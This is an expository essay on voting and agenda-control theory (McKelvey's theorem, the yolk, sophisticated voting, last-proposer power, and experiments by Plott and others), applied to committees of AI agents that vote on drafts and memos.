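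*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested all six speaking orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with differences within them, showed that speaking order significantly affected the agents' attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents leaned further right early in the debate when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. The paper doesn't state how many times each order ran, so it is hard to judge how precise these results are. Each repeat also needs to be a whole debate, because the rounds of one debate influence one another and so aren't independent evidence.

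## Choosing the order of amendments when voters judge each one alone

Voting theory shows how far a controller could move the result with the best possible sequence of proposals, if a proposal replaces the default whenever a majority prefers it. Repeated runs can show that one reordering changed the result, but they don't establish this limit.

The simplest version assumes myopic voters, who compare each proposal with the current default, vote for the one they prefer and ignore later votes. Voting this way can be reasonable. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out that if the controller reveals its proposals one at a time, voters have no real alternative to judging each on its own. An AI agent that sees only the default and the next proposal is in the same position.

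### Three votes to a worse draft

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four options, which are drafts w, x, y and z here. The controller likes w best, and the default is z.

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

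The controller proposes y, then x, then w:

1. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to z, so y becomes the default.
2. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so x becomes the default.
3. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so w becomes the default, and voting ends.

All three voters rank the original z above the final w, even though a majority approved every step and nobody made a mistake in any vote.

In each ranking, w comes directly below z. Without w, the rankings are those of the three agents who had to choose among memos about the new software version, where z is "release now", x is "small group first" and y is "postpone". Draft w could then be "release now" with an error in the installation instructions. Every agent prefers the memo without the error, but agents 1 and 3 still prefer the flawed memo to releasing the software to a small group first. After three rounds of voting, the committee still recommends releasing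 now, but its memo contains the error.

The controller can repeat the process from w by proposing "postpone" and "small group first", each with the same error, and then "release now" with a second error. If one extra error never matters more to an agent than the choice between two recommendations, every amendment passes and each round leaves the memo slightly worse.

The final draft depends on both the order of proposals and when voting stops. If the controller must propose each of the three alternatives once, only one of the six possible orders results in w, while two result in x and three in y. With the order y, x, w, the controller can get any of the four drafts by ending the process after zero, one, two or three votes. It must also prevent a fourth vote, because z would win unanimously if anyone could propose it again.

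### McKelvey's theorem

With four drafts, the controller needs the voters to have a suitable set of rankings. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that they almost always do when drafts can vary by degrees along two or more dimensions. For a memo, one dimension might be how strongly it recommends release and another how technical its language is. Each draft is a point in this space, and each voter prefers drafts closer to their own ideal point.

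The theorem concerns spaces in which, for every draft, there is another that a majority prefers. In such a space, a finite sequence of drafts leads from any draft s to any draft t, with a majority preferring each draft to the one before. If voters are myopic, a controller who knows their preferences and can propose as many drafts as it likes can therefore get any result from any starting point, even one that every voter likes less than the starting draft.

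An unbeaten draft is rare because it requires a special symmetry. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideals on either side. With an odd number of voters and preferences based on distance, a draft is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. Five voters meet this condition if one ideal is in the middle and the other four lie in opposite pairs around it, but a small shift in one ideal can break the symmetry. Three voters meet it only if their ideals lie on a straight line. The theorem needs at least two dimensions because, on a single scale, the middle voter's ideal is unbeaten.

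Two later results relax the assumption that preferences depend on distance. In *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978), Schofield required only that preferences be smooth, so that small changes to a draft have predictable effects on how much each voter likes it. A small change then wins if it improves the draft for a majority. Schofield also gave conditions under which a chain of such changes forms a continuous path, so the controller can move the draft without large jumps. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of the proofs.

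*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) assumes only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters rank all the drafts in any neighborhood identically. Under these conditions, a majority path generally exists between almost any two drafts. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions at the boundary of the set of drafts that the cycle includes. Two AI agents that run on the same model with the same instructions might well have the same preferences, which would violate the second assumption.

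### A path with numbers

Suppose three voters have ideal drafts at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the default draft is at (1, 1). The first number might measure how strongly a memo recommends release, and the second how technical it is. Negative numbers would then mean that the memo advises against release or uses unusually plain language. The controller makes four proposals, and the table gives each draft's distance from each voter's ideal. A voter supports a proposal if it would bring the draft closer to that voter's ideal.

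| Draft | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (4, 0) | Distance from (0, 4) | Voters in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | Starting draft |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | (4, 0) and (0, 4) |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | (0, 0) and (4, 0) |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 | (0, 0) and (0, 4) |
| (6.7, 6.7) | 9.48 | 7.22 | 7.22 | (4, 0) and (0, 4) |

The distances follow from Pythagoras's theorem. For example, the voter at (4, 0) is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 from the starting draft and √(1.1² + 2.9²) = 3.10 from the first proposal, so it votes yes. After four votes, every voter is more than twice as far from the draft as it was at the start.

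In each vote, two voters gain a little and the third loses a lot. The winners' distances fall by 0.04 to 0.13, while the loser's rises by 2.7 to 5.5. A majority vote counts how many voters prefer the proposal, regardless of how strongly. The controller changes which voter loses, so every voter eventually takes a large loss.

This path can continue without limit. Each further round of three votes moves the draft 3.8 units outward in both coordinates, to (10.5, 10.5), then (14.3, 14.3). After 79 votes in total, the draft is beyond (100, 100).

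### Why a path always exists

Each proposal in the table is almost a mirror image of the default. The line through (4, 0) and (0, 4) is a median line, with two voters on it and the third to one side. The mirror image of (1, 1) in this line is (3, 3), and any voter on the line is equally far from both points. The controller proposes (2.9, 2.9), just short of the mirror image, so the two voters on the line are slightly closer to the proposal than to the default. In the next two votes, the controller does the same with the horizontal and vertical sides of the triangle formed by the voters' ideals.

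The step works with any odd number of voters. If the default lies off a median line, the voters on the line or beyond it form a majority, and they all prefer a proposal directly across the line from the default, provided it is closer to the line than the default is. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online introduction to McKelvey's theorem, illustrates this with five voters. The controller draws a line with the default on one side and three voters on the line or on the other side, then proposes such a point and wins those three votes.

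Such steps can lead outward only if the median lines do not all pass through one point. If they do, reflecting the draft across any of them leaves it exactly as far from that point as before. Stopping short of the mirror image brings the draft closer, so majority votes can only move it inward. If the median lines do not all meet at one point, we can still define a center.

Feld and colleagues use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. In the numerical example, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with its center at about (1.17, 1.17) and a radius, r, of about 1.17. In two dimensions, at least three median lines touch the edge of the yolk without crossing it. Wherever the default is, at least one of these lines has the default and the center on the same side. The default's mirror image in that line is on the other side, so it is further from the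 center than the default. The controller can stop just short of the mirror image and still move outward, then repeat the step from the new position.

Once the default is more than 2r further from the center than the chosen target is, the target beats it, so one more amendment reaches the target. The line halfway between the two drafts then passes more than r from the center, with the center on the target's side. The median line parallel to this halfway line passes within r of the center, so it also lies on the target's side, and a majority of the voters are closer to the target than to the default.

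Suppose the controller wants the draft at (−3, 4). This proposal loses against the starting draft at (1, 1), because only the voter at (0, 4) prefers it. It wins on a fifth vote, after the four votes in the table have moved the default away from the voters at (0, 0) and (0, 4). The voter at (0, 0) is then 9.48 from the default and 5 from the proposal, and the voter at (0, 4) is 7.22 from the default and 3 from the proposal, so both vote yes.

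### What the theorem leaves open

McKelvey's theorem shows that a path exists, but not how many votes it takes or whether a committee would follow it without guidance. Feld and colleagues showed that the number of votes depends on the yolk's radius, r. A single vote can move the draft at most 2r further from the yolk's center, so k votes can move it at most 2kr further.

In the numerical example, 2r is about 2.34. The starting draft is 0.24 units from the center, so four votes could move it to at most 9.6 units away. The path in the table reaches 7.8. If the voters' preferences were closer to symmetrical and the yolk had a tenth of the radius, moving the draft that far would take at least 33 votes.

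Moving inward is much easier. From any default, a controller can reach any draft closer to the center in at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk. In the example, the controller could propose (1, 1) when the default is (6.7, 6.7) and win unanimously. Random proposals from a wide area would therefore tend to undo an outward move soon afterward.

Outward paths also require large jumps. The last vote in the table moves the draft 13.4 units but takes it only 2.2 units farther from the center. Feld and colleagues calculated how far a draft can move outward in one vote if no proposal may be more than six units from the default. With a yolk of radius 1, the limit is 0.58 units for a draft 10 units from the center and 0.2 units for a draft 30 units away. Without that restriction, the limit would be 2 units in both cases.

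The controller also needs precise information. In the third vote, the voter at (0, 4) supports a proposal that is only 0.04 units closer than the default. The proposal could fail if that voter ignored differences below 0.05, or if the controller slightly misjudged the voter's ideal point. The controller can leave a bigger margin by stopping further short of each mirror image, but the draft then moves more slowly. If it stops 1 unit short in each coordinate instead of 0.1, a lap of three votes moves the draft outward by 2 units in each coordinate instead of 3.8.

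Feld and colleagues expect the yolk usually to be small compared with the spread of the voters' ideals, and smaller still when there are many voters. A controller of a large assembly would then have little room to influence the outcome. A controller can have more room with a panel of three AI agents, because the yolk can take up much of the triangle between their ideals, as it does in the example.

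### The flying club

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried to use an agenda to influence a real decision. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the size and composition of its aircraft fleet, and they had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, on which members held strong, conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

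With a few hundred options, a controller can instead set an agenda that sorts the options into groups and has voters choose which group to keep. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, define the agenda as the groupings in which a committee considers its options for adoption or elimination. A vote between groups is harder to predict than a vote between two drafts, because each voter must judge a group's worth before knowing which of its options will win.

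Suppose the three agents that ranked the software memos first vote on whether to release now or choose between the other two options. If each agent judges that pair by the option it likes better, agents 2 and 3 vote against releasing now because the pair contains their first choices, and "small group first" then beats "postpone". If each agent judges the pair by the option it likes less, agent 3 votes with agent 1 to avoid the risk of "small group first", its last choice, and "release now" wins on the first vote.

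Either way, the controller can get any of the three memos by choosing the right first question. If the agents judge a group by its best member, singling out "release now" leads to "small group first", singling out "small group first" leads to "postpone", and singling out "postpone" leads to "release now". If they judge a group by its worst member, the memo singled out wins. A controller that guesses wrong about how the agents judge groups will therefore get the wrong memo, even if it knows every agent's ranking.

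Levine and Plott developed a mathematical model of this kind of influence, applied it to the club's decision and ran several series of laboratory experiments. They concluded that the agenda is a major factor in what a group chooses and that its influence is systematic enough to model. The club met only once, so its decision alone can't show what the same members would have chosen under another agenda. In a laboratory, researchers can set participants' preferences by paying them according to the outcome, then vary the agenda while keeping those preferences fixed.

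Plott and Levine wrote that controlling the agenda appeared to be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that they did not yet know the limits of that range. Their 1975 working paper became two articles, one in a law review in 1977 and one in an economics journal in 1978, so the articles shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The evidence supports the claim that a well-informed controller can steer a committee, but it is not a test of McKelvey's stronger claim that a controller can reach any point in a space, since the club had a fixed list of fleets and voted on groups of them.

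### Committees without a controller

In other experiments, committees chose from the kind of space McKelvey described, but nobody controlled the sequence. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Plott had five-member committees choose a point on a two-dimensional map. Each member earned more money the closer the final point was to their own ideal. The default began at the edge of the map, in a place nobody liked. Members could propose a new point or propose to stop, and a majority vote decided each proposal.

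In one series, the members' ideals were arranged so that one point was unbeaten. In another, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal slightly, which removed the unbeaten point. According to McKelvey's theorem, majority paths then exist between any two points on the map. But the final points were only slightly more spread out and still clustered near the middle.

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (Sauermann, 2016) used the same two arrangements but had each committee make many decisions in a row, which gave the draft more chances to move. Again, removing the unbeaten point had no noticeable effect. But even when an unbeaten point existed, the committees' choices moved away from it during the experiment. The model of voters who care only about distance from their own ideals therefore did not fully explain how these people voted, and an unbeaten draft may be less stable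 than the theory predicts.

These results are consistent with McKelvey's theorem, which is about what paths exist, not which one a committee will take. No committee member had sole control of the proposals, so anyone who disliked an extreme proposal could answer it with a moderate one. A committee can move back toward the center in a few votes, but it needs a long, carefully chosen sequence to move far away. The experiments suggest that the danger comes less from cycles than from giving one party control over which proposals come up and when voting stops.

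In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues tested a more precise prediction, that committees choose drafts in the uncovered set, with groups of five and of 35 people. Draft A covers draft B if A beats B and also beats everything that B beats. The uncovered set consists of the drafts that no other draft covers. With preferences based on distance, this set lies within 4r of the center of the yolk. The committees' choices were overwhelmingly in or near the set, and when the researchers changed the members' preferences, the choices moved with it. Within the set, majorities could still sometimes overturn one another's decisions.

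In the numerical example, 4r is about 4.7, so the path leaves the uncovered set by its third vote, when the draft is 5.6 units from the center. In the four-draft example, z covers w because z beats both w and x, the only draft that w beats. No draft covers x, y or z, so w, the controller's favorite, is the only one of the four outside the uncovered set.

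## Choosing the order of amendments when voters look ahead

The controller in the four-draft example relied on voters who ignored later votes. A voter who looks ahead compares the final draft that would result from accepting an amendment with the one that would result from rejecting it. Some sequences of proposals fail with such voters, but the controller can often find another that works.

In the example of the three software memos, "release now" beats "small group first", which beats "postpone", which beats "release now". Suppose the agents first choose between "release now" and "small group first", then compare the winner with "postpone". Myopic agents end up with "postpone". Foresighted agents reason backward from the second vote, in which "postpone" would beat "release now" but lose to "small group first". They see that choosing "release now" in the first vote would lead to "postpone".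 Agents 1 and 2 prefer "small group first" to "postpone", so they vote for it in the first vote and it wins. Agent 1 does this even though "release now" is its first choice, because "postpone" is its last.

With foresighted agents, the memo left out of the first vote loses its advantage and wins only if it is a Condorcet winner. Horan (2021) proves in *Agendas in legislative decision-making* that one draft always has this disadvantage, however many drafts a committee compares this way. But each of the three possible first votes leads to a different memo, so the controller can get any of the three by changing the order.

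### Lists of proposals fixed in advance

Suppose the controller announces all its proposals beforehand and can't change them. In the four-draft example, the default is z and the controller likes w best, then x, then y. The list y, x, w led myopic voters to w. Foresighted voters accept y but reject x, because x would lose to w in the last vote and a majority prefers y to w. The committee then votes down w and ends up with y.

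The controller does better by proposing x first and y second. If x fails, y will beat z in the second vote, so the first vote is effectively between x and y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so x passes and then defeats y in the second vote. Voter 1 likes z best but accepts x because rejecting it would lead to y, its last choice. This order is the reverse of the one used with myopic voters, where the controller proposed y first so that x could then replace it.

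No fixed list of amendments leads to w. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, a 1981 conference paper published in 1984, Shepsle and Weingast showed that when everyone acts strategically, a fixed list can't lead to a draft that the default covers. The default covers a draft if it beats both that draft and everything that draft beats. Any other draft beats the default or beats something that does, so it is at most two majority votes away. Here y beats the default, z, and x beats y, but w beats only x, so w is three votes away from z. The uncovered set, here x, y and z, therefore contains the drafts that a controller with a fixed list can get whatever the default is.

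The two-vote limit holds because the final draft must beat every other outcome that passing one of the proposals could lead to. If the final draft were more than two votes from the default, the default would beat it and all those other outcomes, so no proposal would pass.

The limit matters most when drafts vary by degrees. Feld and colleagues' limit on each vote implies that a fixed list, however long, can move a draft at most 4r further from the center of the yolk, where r is the yolk's radius. In the example with three voters and a default at (1, 1), the final draft must be within about 4.9 units of the center, whereas a controller could lead myopic voters past (100, 100). The controller can still get (2.9, −2.8), which the myopic path reached after two votes, by proposing it first and (2.9, 2.9) second.

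*Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) derives the exact conditions under which a draft can win this kind of vote and shows that they can exclude some uncovered drafts as well. The drafts that meet these conditions are now called the Banks set. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) arrives at the same set in a model where the agenda itself has to be in equilibrium.

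All these limits assume that voters know one another's preferences. According to *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* (1988), the two-vote limit can fail without that knowledge, and a Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone ranks it first. Nonbinding straw polls can also change the result. AI agents that see only the drafts and the vote totals would not know one another's preferences.

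### When the first approved draft is final

Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that the earlier results covered only amendment agendas, in which each vote compares two drafts and the winner goes on to the next vote. Legislatures often use other kinds of agenda. When Ordeshook and Schwartz allowed every kind found in common parliamentary practice, the controller's influence grew, even with strategic voters.

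In an alternative procedure, voters consider one draft at a time, and the first to win a majority is final. Suppose the controller lists w, then x, then y, and z stands if all three fail. Voters who look ahead know that y would beat z in the third vote, so they would treat the second vote as a choice between x and y, and x would pass. They therefore treat the first vote as a choice between w and x, and w passes. The controller gets its favorite from a fixed list, even though every voter prefers z to w.

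The list is the myopic sequence in reverse. The same method works for a chain of any length, so the controller can get any draft that a series of majority votes can reach from the default. In the spaces that McKelvey studied, that is almost any draft. A protocol that stops at the first approved draft uses fewer tokens than one that keeps amending, but it can give more power to whoever wrote the list.

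### Proposals that depend on the last vote

A controller doesn't have to fix its list in advance. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the paper with the four-draft example, the controller chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. The disadvantage is that the controller can no longer commit to proposals it won't want to make later, and foresighted voters know that.

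For any default p, let ϕ(p) be the controller's favorite among p itself and the drafts that beat p. Only y beats z, so ϕ(z) = y. Only x beats y, so ϕ(y) = x. Both w and z beat x, and the controller prefers w, so ϕ(x) = w. Nothing is better for the controller than w, so ϕ(w) = w. Ali and colleagues call ϕ the favorite-improvement mapping and prove that with T rounds left, the final draft is the result of applying ϕ to the default T times:

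| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

Backward induction, which starts from the last vote, gives the same results:

1. In the last round, nobody has anything further to anticipate. The controller proposes ϕ(p) and gets it, which explains the first column of results.
2. With two rounds left and y as the default, the controller proposes x. If x passes, the last round turns it into w. If x fails, the last round turns y into x. A majority prefers w to x, so x passes.
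3. With three rounds left and z as the default, the controller proposes y. If y passes, the final draft is w. If y fails, two rounds remain and the final draft is x. A majority again prefers w to x, so y passes.

The proposals are y, x and w, the same list that failed when the controller had to fix it in advance. With the fixed list, voters can keep y by rejecting x in the second round, because only w is left and w loses to y. An adaptive controller would respond to that rejection by proposing x again in the last round, and x would win, so rejecting x no longer protects y.

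Foresight also changes who supports the proposals. Myopic voters passed each of the three with a different majority. When voters look ahead, every vote is a choice between w and x, so voters 1 and 3 pass all three proposals. In the first round, voter 1 even votes for y, the draft it likes least.

The controller could also propose w immediately. Rejecting it would lead to x, so voters 1 and 3 would accept it, and w would survive the other two rounds. A majority would then have voted for w over z, although every voter ranks z higher. When agents look ahead, an agent's vote for a draft is therefore poor evidence that the agent prefers it to the one it replaced.

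### When the controller always gets its favorite

Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every draft except the controller's favorite, there is another draft that both the controller and a majority of voters prefer to it. Their first theorem assumes that the set of drafts, X, is finite, that the number of voters is odd, and that the controller and all voters have strict preferences over the drafts. With at least |X| − 1 rounds, the controller gets its favorite from every default in every equilibrium if and only if the choice is manipulable.

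At most |X| − 1 rounds are needed, because each application of ϕ either leaves the draft alone or replaces it with one the controller likes better, so a replaced draft never returns. If the choice is manipulable, the process can stop only at the controller's favorite draft; otherwise, it can get stuck at another one.

In a second example from the paper, the controller can do no better than x. The controller has the same preferences as before, but a majority now prefers x to both w and z, and w to y. With z as the default, the controller would like voters to accept w for fear of getting y. But if w failed, the controller would propose x in the last round, because x also beats z and the controller prefers it to y. Voters foresee this, so they reject w and get x.

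A fixed list works better here. If the controller has to propose w and then y, rejecting w really does lead to y, so w passes. The controller gains by making a threat that it would not want to carry out. The two examples therefore rank the controller's options differently:

| What the controller can do | Drafts within its reach | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a list of amendments in advance | Those at most two majority votes from the default | x | w |
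| Choose each proposal after the last vote | Those that repeated use of ϕ leads to | w | x |
| Commit to a proposal for every possible default | Those that any chain of majority votes leads to | w | w |

The last option combines flexibility with commitment and is never worse than the other two. A human chair may struggle to make that commitment credible. A program could make it credible if the agents can read its rules and know that nobody will change them during the process.

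Manipulable choices are uncommon when there are few drafts. Of the 216 ways three voters can rank three drafts, 74 make the choice manipulable for a controller with a given ranking. In 68 of those, the controller's favorite is a Condorcet winner anyway, so cycles help them in only six.

The condition is much easier to meet when drafts can vary by degrees along several dimensions and everyone prefers drafts closer to their own ideal:

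- **One dimension:** The controller can't improve on any draft between its own ideal and the middle voter's.
- **Two dimensions:** The condition fails whenever the controller's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals enclose. In the three-voter example, a controller whose ideal is (−3, 4) is in this position.
- **Three or more dimensions:** The condition holds for almost every arrangement of ideals, even if the controller's ideal is far from a tight cluster of voters.

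The third dimension helps because it gives the controller more directions in which to move the draft sideways, and small sideways moves barely increase the draft's distance from the controller's ideal. If the draft is 10 units from that ideal, a move of 0.1 units at right angles to the direction of the ideal leaves it 10.0005 units away. In three dimensions, the controller can choose from a whole plane of sideways directions, and at least one of them almost always brings the draft closer to a majority. A further step of 0.001 units toward the controller's ideal more than makes up for its loss, and if both steps are small enough, the same majority still gains. In two dimensions, there are only two sideways directions, and it is possible that neither helps a majority.

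A controller can therefore gain by adding a third issue to a two-dimensional decision, even if the default already matches its wishes on that issue. The proof requires that no four ideals, including the controller's, lie in one plane. Two AI agents with identical ideals violate this condition, because their shared ideal and any two others lie in one plane. If more than half of the agents share an ideal, that ideal is a Condorcet winner, and once it is the default, the controller can't get any other outcome.

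Side payments also let the controller manipulate any choice. These are usually money, but AI agents might instead trade space in a shared report. If voters resolve ties consistently, the controller then needs only n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, where n is the number of voters and q the number of votes required. With nine voters and five votes required, each amendment can pass without four of the voters, and 9/4 rounds up to three. The controller still needs three rounds if six votes are required, but nine if eight are required. The result doesn't apply if every voter has a veto.

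With an adaptive controller and a finite set of drafts, it usually makes no difference whether approval ends the process or only changes the default. Ali and colleagues show that either rule gives the same final draft if it applies to every proposal. An adaptive controller therefore doesn't gain the extra power that a controller with a fixed list has when the first approved draft is final.

### When only some voters look ahead

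An adaptive controller with enough rounds can move the draft from z to w whether all the voters are myopic or all are foresighted. Ali and colleagues do not settle the cases in between, but suspect that the outcome depends on how far each voter looks ahead.

The four-draft example supports that suspicion. Suppose the controller has at least three rounds, only one voter looks ahead, and both the controller and that voter know this. If voter 1 is the one who looks ahead, the controller still gets w. If it is voter 2, the controller gets only x, and if it is voter 3, only y.

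Voter 2 can stop w because it has the deciding vote when y is the default. Voter 1 likes y least, so it accepts any change, and voter 3 likes y best, so it rejects every change. Voter 2 wants x, but knows that the controller would use any remaining round to replace x with w. It therefore rejects x until the last round and then accepts it. So more foresight doesn't always reduce the controller's power, and replacing one agent with a more farsighted model could help or hurt the others.

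### When several agents can propose

The adaptive controller makes every proposal, whereas in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006), committee members take turns proposing in an order everyone knows. Each proposal replaces the default if it wins a majority. The committee has an odd number of members, at least five, with strict preferences over a finite set of options.

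If there is a Condorcet winner, it becomes the final choice when a majority of members can propose, or when at least one proposer likes it best. Once it is the default or the current proposal, foresighted voters make sure it prevails. If the committee were heading for another outcome, a majority of members would prefer the Condorcet winner, and when a majority can propose, at least one member who prefers it gets a turn to propose it.

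Without a Condorcet winner, the last proposer can be nearly a dictator. Bernheim and colleagues first consider projects that each benefit one member but burden every member. Suppose five agents each want to add an appendix to a shared report. Each appendix gives 10 points to the agent that wants it and takes about 2 points from every agent, with small differences so that no agent is indifferent.

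If there is only one round and the report starts with no appendices, the proposer adds its own appendix and the two others that lower the agents' scores least. Three agents gain about 4 points each, and the other two lose about 6 each. If at least four agents get to propose, or the last proposer also has an earlier turn, the report ends up with only the last proposer's appendix. That agent gains about 8 points, while the others lose about 2 each and would all have preferred no appendices.

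The last proposer needs only two other votes, so it always leaves out the appendices of at least two agents. Those two would bear part of the burden of other agents' appendices without getting their own, so they want as few as possible. Together with the last proposer, they form a majority that prefers the last proposer's appendix alone to anything else the last round could produce. That result is therefore a Condorcet winner among the possible final results, and the committee chooses it. Giving more agents a turn to propose makes this outcome more likely.

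The theorem also requires each project to cost less than any M − 1 projects combined, where M is the size of the smallest majority. In addition, any group of M or fewer members must be able to fund all its own projects and leave each of its members better off. Both conditions hold in the appendices.

The last proposer often wins even when few agents get a turn. With five agents, costs like these, and no agent proposing twice in a row, at least 95 percent of the possible proposer orders in a three-round process end with only the last proposer's appendix, regardless of the default. With two rounds, that minimum falls to 30 percent.

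Other kinds of distribution give similar results. When members divide a fixed prize and at least two rounds remain, the last proposer gets at least half. In a large committee whose members resolve ties consistently, the last proposer gets nearly everything. But when the options lie on a single scale and the middle voter's ideal is a Condorcet winner, the last proposer has no special power if enough members can propose. The last proposer's power also depends on the others knowing who will propose near the end, so making the choice of proposer unpredictable can weaken it.

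### Why a known last round gives power

These results all depend on a last round that everyone can foresee. Ali and colleagues compare their adaptive controller with one in a process that has no fixed end. That process stops when the controller proposes to keep the default or loses a vote. Diermeier and Fong studied it in 2011, and *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) developed it further.

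In the original four-draft example, the controller gets less when voters look ahead. If w is the default, it keeps w. If x is the default, it proposes w and wins. If y is the default, nothing else can pass, because voters know that accepting x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w. If z is the default, the controller can therefore get y but nothing better.

A last round lets the controller offer x as a final draft. Without a last round, it can't credibly promise to leave x alone, because it would always want to replace x with w. If the draft starts at z, the controller still gets y, as it would with a single round. If the draft starts at y, the controller can't change it, although a single round would have given it x.

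When the set of drafts is finite and preferences are strict, extra rounds never hurt the controller as long as the process has a known end. Without a known end, the controller never does better than it would with one round. A controller might therefore invent a deadline, for example by tying the decision to something that has a real one.

In the open-ended process, the drafts that last form a stable set, here w and y. The controller and a majority never both prefer one draft in the set to another. For every draft outside the set, the set contains a draft that they both prefer to it.

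Anesi and Seidmann extend the analysis to several proposers. The process ends when none of them can or will change the default. They compare this with the European Union's Council of Ministers, which makes more than 80 percent of its decisions without a final vote. If every voter can propose, a Condorcet winner still prevails from any default. But the order of proposers can matter. When nobody is indifferent between any two drafts and there is only one stable set, a chair who sets the order can do no better than to propose last.

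The model of open-ended revision doesn't always give a clear prediction. If all three agents can propose software memos, no stable set exists, so the model has no equilibrium in which agents follow fixed rules based only on the current situation. *One-deviation principle and dynamic voting* (Vartiainen, 2012) proves that a solution exists if choices can also depend on what happened earlier.

Someone who sets the number of revision rounds can therefore have much of the controller's power without writing a proposal. In the original four-draft example, foresighted voters end up with z if zero rounds are announced, y if one, x if two and w if three. Someone who also chooses the proposals can get w by announcing at least three rounds. Someone who sets only the number of rounds can keep w out by allowing fewer than three or by not fixing a final round.

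The outcome also depends on what the agents know about the limit on rounds. Suppose they expect three rounds, and they accept the controller's proposals of y and then x because they expect the final draft to be w. If the process stops without warning after two rounds, the final draft is x.

A program that stops when a proposal fails usually also has a limit on rounds or tokens. If the instructions tell agents that they are in round 7 of 10, the controller can use that deadline. Even a limit that is secret at first can restore the controller's power if the agents learn of it early enough. Three rounds' notice is enough when side payments are possible and a simple majority decides.

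## Whether AI agents behave like the voters in the theorems

The theorems about amendments assume that every voter has a ranking of the drafts and keeps it until voting ends. An agenda controller gains real power only if majority preferences form a cycle and the controller knows those preferences. How much power it gains depends on whether the voters look ahead to later votes. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on people, but few on AI agents.

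### How often majorities run in a cycle

With three voters and three drafts, a cycle occurs 5.6 percent of the time if all rankings are equally likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with at least three voters, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n options approaches 1 exponentially fast as n increases. The paper is about people ranking a language model's responses, but the proof also applies to agents ranking drafts.

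The proof assumes that voters draw their rankings at random from the same distribution, known as the Luce model. Each option has a positive weight, and a voter builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next option with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights are equal, all rankings are equally likely.

A cycle doesn't always help a controller, because it may involve only drafts that lose to a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues also studied how often a Condorcet winner exists. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability falls roughly in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where n is the number of drafts, m is the number of voters and ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) had already established this rate for an odd number of voters and equally likely rankings. With three voters the exponent is −1/2, so once there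 are many drafts, quadrupling their number roughly halves the probability. When all rankings are equally likely, three voters have a Condorcet winner 94 percent of the time with three drafts, about 68 percent with ten and about 26 percent with 100.

Real preferences are less random. In *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) used 135 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a library of real preference data, to calculate which options a controller could make win by choosing the order, assuming that everyone votes by their ranking. In the 108 sets with three or four options, no order of amendments changed the winner. All 108 must therefore have had a Condorcet winner. If all rankings were equally likely, an average of 11 to 14 of these sets would have lacked one. In the other 27 sets, which had between 7 and 242 options, a controller could make an average of only 3.5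 percent of the originally losing options win.

Choosing the order was more effective when the first option to win a majority was final. The averages were then 15.7 percent for the small sets and 8.1 percent for the large ones. Under this procedure, Bredereck and colleagues assume that people vote for an option only if they prefer it to everything still to come, so even a Condorcet winner can lose. Suppose the three agents with the software memos rank them as follows:

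- **Agent 1:** release now, small group first, postpone
- **Agent 2:** small group first, postpone, release now
- **Agent 3:** postpone, small group first, release now

"Small group first" beats both other memos in one-to-one votes, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But if it comes up first, only agent 2 votes for it, because each of the others prefers a memo that hasn't come up yet. "Postpone" then wins. A Condorcet winner is certain to win only if it comes up last or second to last.

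These findings are compatible with the theorem, since most of the sets had few options and people's opinions are rarely independent. AI agents may agree even more than people do. If two of three agents share a ranking, the majority relation follows that ranking and can't contain a cycle. But designers often give agents conflicting roles, and an engineer, a lawyer and a salesperson might well rank three memos in ways that produce a majority cycle.

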